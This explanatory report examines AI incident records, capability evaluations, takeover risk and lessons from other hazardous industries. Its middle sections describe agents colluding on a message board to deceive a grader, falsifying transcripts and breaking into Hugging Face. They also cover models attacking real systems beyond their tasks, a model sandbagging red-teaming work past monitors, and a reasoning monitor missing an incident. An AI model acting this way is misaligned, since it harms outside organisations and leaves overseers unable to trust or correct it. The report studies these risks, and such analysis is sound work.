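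This is reasonable evidence that use has grown faster than reported incidents, but weaker evidence that AI has become safer to use. There are only three yearly data points, and Trout and colleagues suspect that journalists increasingly ignore routine failures, which would make the improvement look larger than it is. The companies' figures include harm they prevented and rise when a company looks harder for abuse. In the only comparison that takes both figures from the same company, OpenAI's moderation actions grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so moderation actions per message fell by only about 12%.

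The incident rate also depends on the denominator. If millions of people start asking chatbots for recipes, incidents per message will fall even if every dangerous use stays just as dangerous.

If the main result is right even so, the chance of an incident per use in the report's opening formula has fallen by about 80%, but use has grown so much that there are still nearly four times as many incidents. Total harm will have risen unless the average incident has become about three quarters less severe. Trout and colleagues think severity is rising, at least among the worst incidents, as people give AI systems more important work.

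### One harm measured against its exposure

A general index has to combine scams, lawsuits and banned accounts, so Mengesha and colleagues prefer to follow one kind of harm at a time. They begin with conversations in which US users seek support about suicide or self-harm, and ask in how many of them the chatbot encourages it or fails to discourage it.

OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. Mengesha and colleagues applied that rate to the estimated number of US chatbot users and got about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They also used OpenAI's figures to estimate that the chatbot responded badly in 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of conversations with bad responses thus rose by about two thirds, while their share of the total fell from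 60% to 33%.

More people were harmed even though each conversation was safer. Both results are needed, because the first alone would suggest that chatbots were becoming more dangerous and the second alone that the problem was shrinking.

However, the fall in the rate is based on OpenAI's own tests of its models. The estimate of harm is the estimate of exposure multiplied by the share of bad responses in those tests, so it applies OpenAI's reported improvement to every company's chatbots. That improvement may not hold for the companion characters that are popular with teenagers. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, their model gave a 59% chance that exposure was rising while harm per conversation fell, and a 10% chance that both were rising. In the remaining cases, the data were inconclusive.

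They also tried the method on cyberattacks and deepfake scams, and could not classify either. They could classify voice-cloning fraud, but only with a weak measure of exposure that didn't show how many people the fraudsters had targeted. Attackers don't report their attempts, and failed attacks mostly go unrecorded. This gap is serious because cyberattacks are among the more likely ways for AI to do very large harm.

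### From a refund to a wrongful death

Trout and colleagues trace the worst losses through a few well-known cases. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline later had to pay the customer about 800 Canadian dollars. In 2025, a Minnesota solar company, Wolf River Electric, was suing Google over false claims in its AI search results. The company says those claims cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Families have brought a growing number of wrongful-death suits over chatbots, many after suicides. Trout and colleagues expect these could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars each.

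Incidents follow a less clear order of severity if we include other kinds of AI. An Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, four years before the invented refund. The chatbot cases show that chatbots began to appear in serious disputes once people trusted them with serious matters.

The growing number of incidents would, by itself, also tend to make the worst one more severe. If the incident index grew steadily, about 56% of the incidents from 2023 to 2025 happened in 2025. There would then be about a 56% chance that the worst one happened that year, even if incidents had not become more severe. Better evidence of rising severity is that people now use AI for tasks in which a mistake or deliberate misuse can do more damage.

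Hacking is the clearest example. In September 2025 attackers tricked Claude into helping with a spying campaign against 30 organisations. CircleID, an internet news site, reported that only a handful of the intrusions succeeded, but that the AI did 80–90% of the work without direct human control. People still chose the targets. In the break-ins that came to light the following summer, AI systems broke into organisations that nobody had told them to attack.

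### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began testing its models' hacking skills using tens of thousands of AI agents. Each agent was supposed to work alone to break into a practice target and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, noticed that other agents were running at the same time, and set up a message board. "We've found other agents!" one of them wrote in its reasoning. About 1,200 agents joined the board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

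Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But they believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that got an answer improperly, so they organised large projects to deceive it. One agent handed out about a tenth of the assignments while it was active. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing so that others could learn from the results.

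The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects. METR concluded that the main motive was to find out how the grader worked, rather than to steal the answers. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it went beyond their assigned tasks. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents were worried about, so the agents could have handed in the answers they already had.

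The agents also looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it on a small scale.

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company chose which dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, although they say these agents are often unreliable. Their exact counts are therefore less certain than the main story, which the messages in the transcripts support well.

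The known damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the agents had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but that there was no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets. The company later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026) says the agents had reached five customer datasets, a database and some of the company's source code, but that no unauthorised change to its software had gone out to users. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also got into other outside companies' systems.

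The incident could have done much more harm. Developers around the world download models and data from Hugging Face, so an attacker who altered them could reach many organisations at once. Dubach warns that the agents may have had the access to make such changes, even though none went out. They seem to have had no reason to make them, because altering other people's software would not have helped them pass a test.

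### The Claude incidents

Nine days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The January event became the fourth such case. In all four cases Anthropic was testing a model's hacking skills, and the test instructions stated that the model had no internet access. An outside partner had built the tests and left the connection open by mistake.

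Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into several outside accounts and stopped when it identified them as real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public site from which programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

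In July, Anthropic said that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed, as they had written in their reasoning, that everything was simulated. By September, it thought it had trusted those statements too much. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but generally continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies that saw the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise that the systems were real.

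Anthropic says the models pursued their tasks recklessly and interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. It found no goals beyond the task, no cooperation between copies and no attempt to hide anything. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and METR had not yet carried out an independent investigation when the company published its assessment. But the assessment is harsher than the company's first account, and the experiments behind it are better evidence of the models' motives than their own explanations.

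Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. The testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and it took unauthorised actions online.

So many disclosures in one summer look like a sudden outbreak partly because companies had started looking for incidents, and because at least one incident was already half a year old when it was disclosed.

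### Which incident was the worst

None of the break-ins is known to have killed anyone, so in a ranking by deaths they would come below a single suicide. Ranking incidents by the number of people affected requires a different kind of case. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes how people used the chatbot Grok to make fake sexual images of others without their consent, at a peak rate of about 6,700 images an hour, which would produce about 160,000 images in a full day.

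The table compares four incidents that involve generative AI, with the highest in each column in bold.

| Incident | Deaths | Money lost | People affected | Potential harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A suicide that led to a wrongful-death suit | **One, allegedly caused by a chatbot** | Perhaps millions of dollars in a settlement | One person and those close to them | Similar conversations with other users |
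| Wolf River Electric's dispute with Google | None | **Tens of millions of dollars, by the company's account** | One company | False claims about other businesses |
| Grok's fake sexual images | None known | Unknown | **Probably many thousands** | More of the same, on other platforms |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | None | Unknown | Hugging Face and some of its customers | **Tampering with software that many organisations use** |

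Each incident is the worst by one measure, so people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about which is the worst. The last column also requires judgement because it concerns things that didn't happen. Claude Mythos 5 could go at the top of that column instead, since its malicious package actually reached fifteen outside systems.

Which incidents rank worst also depends on what counts as an AI incident. Trout and colleagues mention copyright cases over AI training that involve billions of dollars, far more than Wolf River lost. The MIT tracker covers automated systems in general, and it includes a 2018 entry, scored 4 for physical harm, on the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automatic flight-control software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Most people wouldn't call that software AI. If it counts, the worst incident by deaths is years old and killed far more people than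 any chatbot case. Military uses could change the ranking again, but Gomez and colleagues leave them out because existing regulation also excludes them.

### Many small harms

The worst single incident can also account for a small part of the total harm. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that chatbots gave bad responses in about 4 million US conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2025. If, for illustration, one in 100,000 of those responses led to a death that would not otherwise have happened, that would be 40 deaths. Each would be a separate incident, and perhaps only a few would be reported in a newspaper.

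Gomez and colleagues wrote rules that a reporting system could use to decide which incidents need an international response, and tried them on ten cases. The rules worked well for sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored cyberattack. They worked less well for the Grok images and for psychological harm from chatbots, because each image or conversation was too minor to qualify on its own. Both cases qualified only because one rule allowed the assessors to group events with a common cause. Existing laws in California and the EU have no working rule of that kind.

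Neither case, even taken as a group, reached level 4 out of 5 for any one type of harm. Both scored 3 for several types, but the scale had no way to combine those scores. A search for only incidents at level 4 or above would have found nothing.

The scale of such harms is easy to exaggerate, though. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, show signs linked to psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. In any group of several hundred million people, many will show such signs whatever software they use, and some of them may get useful help from a chatbot. The figure is an estimate of how many users are vulnerable. We would need to compare them with similar people who don't use chatbots to know how many of them AI has harmed.

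Gomez and colleagues suggest monitoring continuous AI harm the way banks monitor fraud. Banks expect some fraud all the time and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set level. For AI, an unusual change in the rate or severity of harm would trigger the alarm. Such a system could detect a slow worsening that a list of separate incidents would not show.

### Whether a lesson carries over to another system

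An incident is useful as a warning only if people can tell which other systems it applies to. The software experts Littlewood and Strigini wanted a measure of similarity between programs for this reason. Tang and colleagues have built a rough version for AI, called RiskLens. It finds past incidents that might be relevant to a new product by comparing the wording of their descriptions and features such as the type of technology, the users and the setting.

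They tested RiskLens by having a language model compare its suggestions with those of a simpler system. The language model chose RiskLens in 86% of comparisons, and in 85% when the products were newer than the training data. Twenty-one people who tried RiskLens pointed out missing features, such as existing safeguards and which vulnerable groups a product might affect. After Tang and colleagues added 13 features of this sort and the criteria were revised, the language model chose RiskLens in 91% of comparisons.

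These results show that the suggestions look relevant, at least to a language model. They don't show whether the products later failed in the ways the old incidents suggest, which would be the real test. RiskLens can suggest only past incidents, so it can't help with a kind of failure that first appears in a more capable system.

In 2026, the AI industry did learn from incidents. Anthropic searched its own test records, urged other companies to do the same, and built new tests based partly on the attack on Hugging Face. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. That is an improvement, though the newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated.

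### The record and the rival views

The record's best evidence for the gradual-escalation view comes from the months before the Hugging Face attack. The Next Web reports that in late May an OpenAI team saw models getting out of their test environment and onto the internet, and that an alert in June didn't stop the test. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings. The July attack was a larger version of behaviour the company had already seen. Anthropic likewise says that its incidents were more severe cases of faults it had described in earlier models. These cases are much better evidence of escalation than a sequence from an invented refund to a suicide to a break-in, because those failures have little in common.

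The escalation was mostly in potential harm. A strict form of the observed-harm view counts only actual damage, and by that measure the summer of 2026 might even look like an improvement on the lawsuits.

The gradual-escalation view also predicts a warning. Several warnings came before the attack, but they didn't prevent it. The next warning may be harder to notice. A new system that Anthropic tried out for monitoring models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also accepted the model's claims that everything was simulated. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the people who investigated the Hugging Face attack for METR called it a major warning shot that might be the last.

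The record provides little evidence about a threshold that no system has reached. The agents in these incidents had the short-term goal of finishing a task or passing a test, and even supporters of the cliff-edge argument can expect AIs with such goals to misbehave early. These incidents are therefore about equally likely whether that argument is right or wrong.

These incidents do bear on one question that divides the two sides, which is whether many copies of an AI would act together or expose each other. At OpenAI, hundreds of agents that were supposed to work alone joined a shared attack within days, which should worry anyone who was counting on them to act separately. Anthropic's research model was less consistent. It stopped its attack when it realised the target was real, but usually kept going when researchers reran it from earlier points. Since the same model could do either in nearly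 the same situation, a plan that needed every copy to behave alike might fail because a few didn't.

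## What capability tests show before harm occurs

The incident record covers only what AI systems have already done, while a *dangerous-capability evaluation* measures what a system could do. Testers give the system a harmless version of a harmful task, such as breaking into a simulated company network, and see how far it gets. Nobody is harmed if it succeeds, but success is evidence that similar real networks could be vulnerable.

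OpenAI uses such tests to rate its models. Under its own rules, a model can get the top rating for hacking, "Critical", without having harmed anyone. It qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

Passing a test is usually stronger evidence than failing it. Suppose a model that has some ability passes a test 80% of the time, while a model without it passes 1% of the time by luck. A pass is then 80 times as likely if the model has the ability, but a failure is only about five times as likely if it doesn't. Repeated failures could together be as strong evidence as one pass, unless the same problem, such as bad software settings or too little time, caused them all.

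### Whether abilities arrive in jumps

A sudden jump in capability could make AI abruptly more dangerous, and early research on language models seemed to find such jumps. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which larger models had but smaller ones lacked, and which could not have been predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that all-or-nothing scoring can make steady progress look like a jump.

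An addition test with five-digit answers might give a model credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time would score about 3%. At 80% accuracy per digit it would score 33%, and at 95% it would score 77%. The ability would seem to appear suddenly, even though accuracy per digit rose steadily. If the test gave credit for each correct digit, the jump would disappear.

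But real harms can be all-or-nothing too. A burglar who knows four of the five digits of a door code still can't get in. The twenty-step cyberattack described earlier was also all-or-nothing, and the effect is more extreme in a longer project, such as an attack with 100 steps that fails at the first mistake.

| Chance that each step succeeds | Average number of steps completed | Chance of completing all 100 |
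| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 9 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 19 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 63 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 95 | 90% |

If 1,000 groups each tried this attack once, we would expect no successes at 90% reliability, about six at 95% and 366 at 99%. Someone who judged the danger by completed attacks would see almost none and then hundreds. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore give good reason to doubt that the technology itself improves in jumps, but their point doesn't imply that the harm will grow smoothly.

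Testers could get a warning from the average number of steps completed, shown in the middle column. It doubles between 90% and 95%, while the chance of finishing the attack is still below 1%.

The example assumes that the attacker can't repair mistakes and gets only one attempt. A system that gets 99% of steps right and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes is effectively 99.9% reliable, so learning to notice errors could raise its chance of success from 37% to 90%. An attacker may also be able to try again, as the burglar with four digits can try all ten possibilities for the fifth if nobody is watching. At 90% reliability, an attacker would need about 26,000 attempts for an even chance of at least one success, but at 99%, two attempts give a 60% chance. Where failed attempts take little effort and go unnoticed, harm will begin earlier and rise less abruptly.

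Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, points out that surprising abilities are a problem for risk analysis whichever side is right in the dispute over emergence. If nobody foresaw an ability, nobody prepared for its effects, even if a better scoring method would have made it predictable.

### The length of tasks that models can do

METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, produces a measure on which progress looks smooth. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do self-contained tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI model six times on each task and fits a curve to find the model's 50% *time horizon*, the task length at which it should succeed half the time. Models are typically several times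 faster than people on tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours.

In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and about every 131 days since 2023. The horizon grows by a factor of about 3.6 each year at the slower rate and about seven at the faster one. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a recent doubling time of 129 days as of October 2026, and a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early that year.

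For models released up to March 2025, METR found that exponential growth fitted the horizon much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would approach infinity at a particular date. This is evidence against a sudden jump in general capability during those years. It is weaker evidence about any single ability, because the horizon averages over more than a hundred tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model could therefore go from always failing at a dangerous task to always succeeding while the average barely moved.

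The measure is also running out of difficult tasks. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable, and the newest models have no published horizon. According to Metavert, reviewers found that at least 16% of runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate.

METR's tests also leave a gap in reliability, because they report horizons for 50% and 80% success, while a 100-step attack might need 99% or more at every step. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, which would have to be very short. It hasn't measured the trend at 99%, but expects it to be similar because the 50% and 80% trends are similar to each other.

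### ARC-AGI-3

Scores on a single test can move much faster. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. None of this is dangerous, but a system that could act only in familiar situations would find it hard to escape human control. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says people can solve every game.

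The scores depend on the *harness*, the software around the model. In the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it saves. An adapted harness for OpenAI's models preserves their hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long histories instead of dropping them.

| Models tested in 2026 | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading models at the March launch | Under 1% | – |
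| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | Triple the score, by OpenAI's account |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which many reports compared, came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is 7.8% with 62.7%, which is still a very large rise between July and early September. The rise then slowed, at least for OpenAI's models. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the November score of 70.3%, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) confirms that the 100% came from the adapted harness.

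The harness can change which model scores higher. On ARC Prize's November results list, GPT-6.2 leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 100% to 97.7%. But on the standard harness, Fable 5.2 leads by 79% to 70.3%, according to another of Mowshowitz's posts.

The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which harness, the software used to run a model, is right for testing. ARC Prize wants a standard one so that it can compare models fairly, while OpenAI says that a test always measures the model together with its software. Both positions are reasonable, but for different purposes. The higher score matters more for judging danger, because anyone trying to misuse a model would pick the software that worked best.

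People can also miss an ability that a model already has because of the harness, the software around the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official list got past the first level. With two settings changed and no retraining, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels. So a model that people already use, and have judged safe partly because of a low score, can suddenly become more capable when somebody improves its harness.

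The previous test in the series, ARC-AGI-2, wouldn't have predicted any of this. In November, a smaller model called Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on that test and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

### A simulated company network

The clearest recent evidence about a dangerous ability comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish without help. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI tracks partial progress by recording the average number of steps each model completes. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack.

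The Last Ones was small and weakly defended, and its builders had deliberately left a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from a harder range, with stronger security and no deliberate way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised it, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did in every completed run.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 out of 11, and an unrelated fault cut short its twelfth run. The median cost of a success was about $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, twelve successes in a row are still compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, but even that would be far better than a predecessor that always failed.

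Several conditions favoured the models:

- AISI tested them with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could get them to do.
- No security team was watching or responding, which means that the test couldn't show whether the models would escape detection.
- A setup error gave them more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they effectively started as an intruder who already had a foothold.

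The network was also smaller than most companies', so the models had less to search but fewer ways in. They had no internet access, which worked against them, and AISI thinks they can probably do more than this test showed. GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions, so the gap between the models may be narrower than "never" and "always" suggest.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, helps to explain the change. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had already scored 94% on individual tasks in simulated network attacks and 85% on finding and exploiting flaws, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both. The 100-step example would lead us to expect this combination of modest gains on single tasks and a jump from no successes to success in every attempt on a whole network. Greater reliability probably isn't the whole explanation, though, because AISI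 saw both Astra models form hypotheses about the network, test them and build their own tools, which it had not seen any model do in its ranges before.

Irregular found almost no progress in evading detection, where Sol scored 51% and Astra 52%. AISI's range didn't require this skill, so the result on Zero Energy may be weaker evidence about attacks on a company whose security staff are watching. Irregular also reports that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. But AISI says its results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating, and one criterion for that rating is a new attack on a hardened target. Irregular and AISI may define "hardened" differently.

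Capability tests gave a warning before the harm occurred. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, and OpenAI then launched the model with tighter limits on risky help with hacking. But a test gives very little notice if every model fails it until one always passes. AISI had spent five months building a range it expected to stay difficult for some time, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI says it has had to raise its forecasts repeatedly this year.

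The worst incident so far, the attack on Hugging Face, would have given even less evidence of what GPT-6 Astra could do. OpenAI says Astra had no part in it.

### How far models have moved since 2024

Baum used evidence of this kind to judge the risk of an AI takeover in 2024, when GPT-4 was among the best-known models. Baum listed six abilities an AI might need to take over: improving its own intelligence, planning strategically, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology, and doing economically useful work. A seventh characteristic was having goals that would lead to catastrophe. Baum then compared the list with what researchers had found in the models of the time.

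The models fell far short of the abilities a takeover would require. They were weakest at planning, which Baum thought was arguably the most important of those abilities. In one test, researchers asked GPT-4 for a sentence that would still make sense with its words in reverse order. It offered "We need both to survive", which reverses to "Survive to both need we". People used models as hacking tools, but the models seemed far from able to carry out serious attacks by themselves. Baum concluded that the chance that those models could take over was low, "perhaps very low".

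Much of that reassurance has since gone. The Astra models planned and carried out an attack on a whole network without human help, and GPT-6 Astra finished 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than the median person. In other areas the change is harder to judge. In tests by AISI, GPT-6 Astra created fake identities and slipped malicious code into simulated open-source software projects, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*. That involves deceiving people, but it falls far short of manipulating a government. OpenAI's models have also solved long-standing problems in mathematics, but this doesn't show they could invent technology that would let an AI overpower people.

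Planning is also still uneven. Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as having very high intelligence and very low wisdom, because it solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what its user wants. This poor judgment makes it a worse assistant and might also make it worse at conspiring.

Baum warned that the listed characteristics might be neither necessary nor sufficient for a takeover, so we can't use the list to measure how close one is. But Baum also recommended watching for increases in these abilities, and said that a significant change could justify stronger measures, such as halting further development until the danger was resolved. Hacking ability, at least, has since increased significantly. Someone who was reassured by the 2024 analysis should be less reassured now, even if no AI system had caused any harm in between.

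### Ability and inclination

*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) distinguishes a model's *capabilities*, what it would usually succeed at if it tried, from its *propensities*, what it tends to do. A model may be able to explain how to make a biological weapon but always refuse to do so.

Baum's formula for the risk of a takeover catastrophe keeps the two apart:

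risk = chance that AI is able to take over × chance of catastrophe if it is able.

Capability tests bear mainly on the first term. If that term is 0.1%, the risk can't exceed 0.1%, whatever the AI's goals are. If it rises to 50%, the risk could be anything from zero to 50%, depending on the second term. Capability tests could reassure people about GPT-4 almost on their own. As models improve, any reassurance has to come increasingly from evidence about inclination, which is much harder to get.

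More capable models don't necessarily behave worse. In one of OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised attack target 48% of the time, while the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. Yet GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated software projects in 29.2% of AISI's simulations. Both results can be right because a model's inclination to misbehave depends heavily on the situation, so a 0% rate in one setting is a poor estimate of what the same model will do in another.

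One easy way to study a model's inclinations is to describe a situation and have the model choose what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young think such answers reveal little about an *agent*, meaning a model connected to tools that let it act. In their hypothetical example, a model reads in a questionnaire that it will be replaced tomorrow and is asked whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent in a real office would have to piece together the same facts from a colleague's email about an upgrade, among chats about lunch and a fire safety policy. Nobody would tell it that it faced a moral choice or give it two answers to pick from.

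They accept that their case is preliminary and the question is still open. But if they are right, a model could give excellent answers and still behave badly as an agent, even without intending to deceive.

### When a model recognises the test

Behaviour in a realistic test can also mislead if the model can detect that it is being tested. The model might behave better than it would elsewhere if it predicts that people will punish bad behaviour, or worse if it treats nothing in the test as real.

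Recent models recognise some tests, as the two newer Claude models did in Anthropic's simulated break-in. This makes their harmful actions there less alarming than they look, but only if they can reliably tell simulation from reality. The models in the real break-ins often failed to do that.

Tests of ability have a related weakness, because a model may perform below its ability. In *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, Kovacs (2026) reports that the model underperformed on safety research, including *red-teaming* (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. A capable model can therefore get a low score, and its developer may not notice. This doesn't mean that GPT-6 Astra held back in AISI's test, where it succeeded every time it was able to finish.

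Baum raised this possibility in 2024 and thought it hard to rule out for any AI system. It was mostly theoretical then, because a model that could barely plan was unlikely to be hiding strategic ability, so people could more or less take its failures at face value. That assumption becomes less safe as models become more capable in other respects.

Even a perfectly realistic test can't give an AI a real chance of taking power, which is the gap between Before and After that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. AISI's models had no internet access, so the most they could take over was a made-up company's network. Testers can raise the simulated stakes and see whether behaviour gets worse. If a model behaved well when the stakes were low but badly when they seemed high, that would be strong evidence against trusting it with more power. If it behaved well throughout, the result would be more reassuring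 if the model believed the stakes were real than if it knew they were simulated.

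## How other hazardous industries judge disasters they have not yet had

People who ran railways, aircraft, rockets and reactors also had to judge how bad an accident could be before the worst had happened. In *The first big AI disaster is yet to happen*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke counts 17 years from the first public passenger locomotive to the first railway disaster with mass casualties, which killed at least 50 people in 1842. Passenger flight went 11 years before its first such disaster, which killed 12. ChatGPT is four years old, and at that age neither railways nor passenger flight had had a disaster of this kind, though both had far fewer users.

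Those 12 deaths were a poor guide to later air disasters because early planes carried so few people. In 1977, two jumbo jets collided on a runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people. People could see without accident statistics that bigger planes could kill more people at once, but the likelihood of such an accident was much harder to estimate. The industries that estimated that likelihood well learned mostly from small failures.

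### Challenger's seals

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the space shuttle's booster rockets. Physics Today reported that two NASA engineers had urged a redesign of the seals in 1977, four years before the first shuttle flew. By 1985 the rings regularly had problems, and hot gas had severely eroded one during a launch at 53°F (12°C). In January 1986 NASA launched Challenger at about 36°F (2°C). A seal failed, and all seven crew members died.

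*Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the official report on the accident, describes how officials had reasoned about the earlier damage. On one flight, gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius. Officials concluded that they had "a safety factor of three".

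Feynman answered with the example of a bridge. A bridge built to hold three times its expected load has a safety factor of three. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor at all, because the beam was not supposed to crack. The O-rings were not supposed to erode either. NASA had a formula for predicting erosion, but it came from fitting a curve to data rather than from understanding the process, and some measurements were twice what the curve predicted.

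NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, or one loss in 300 years of daily launches, while working engineers said roughly 1 in 100. Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th flight. The 24 successes before it could hardly settle the disagreement, because the chance of such a run was 79% if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were. Damage to the booster seals on earlier flights was far better evidence, because, as Feynman pointed out, a risk of around 1 in 100 should produce visible trouble and near failures within a reasonable number of flights. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 missions.

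The sociologist Diane Vaughan later named this pattern the *normalisation of deviance*. In Vaughan's account, NASA's staff mostly followed their own rules. Each time a shuttle came back with eroded seals, they treated a little more erosion as normal and used that new standard for their next decision.

Feynman found the same drift in the rules for the shuttle's main engines. US aviation regulators count a cracked turbine blade as a failure, but after finding many cracked blades, NASA staff came to count only a completely broken one. By that definition, no engine had ever failed. Counting AI incidents only when somebody is hurt can produce a clean record in the same way.

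But the main engines also show that engineers can learn from small failures. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds in total, with around 16 serious failures. Thirteen came in the first half of that time and only three in the second, because engineers studied each fault on special test rigs and tried to remove its cause. Feynman still allowed for at least one surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so that came to a risk of 1 in 500 per engine per mission.

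### How people read near misses

Experiments suggest that NASA's mistake is common. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose mission succeeded in one version of the story, failed in another, and escaped failure by luck in a third. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both much more highly than the one whose mission failed. In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss chose riskier options. They seemed to feel safer, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

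Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) found the same effect with natural disasters. Both the general public and specialists in risk analysis and natural hazards were less likely to buy flood insurance when they had information about a near miss. Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) reports that some of them chose no insurance at all, and that people who had escaped an earlier disaster by chance were less willing to evacuate before a hurricane.

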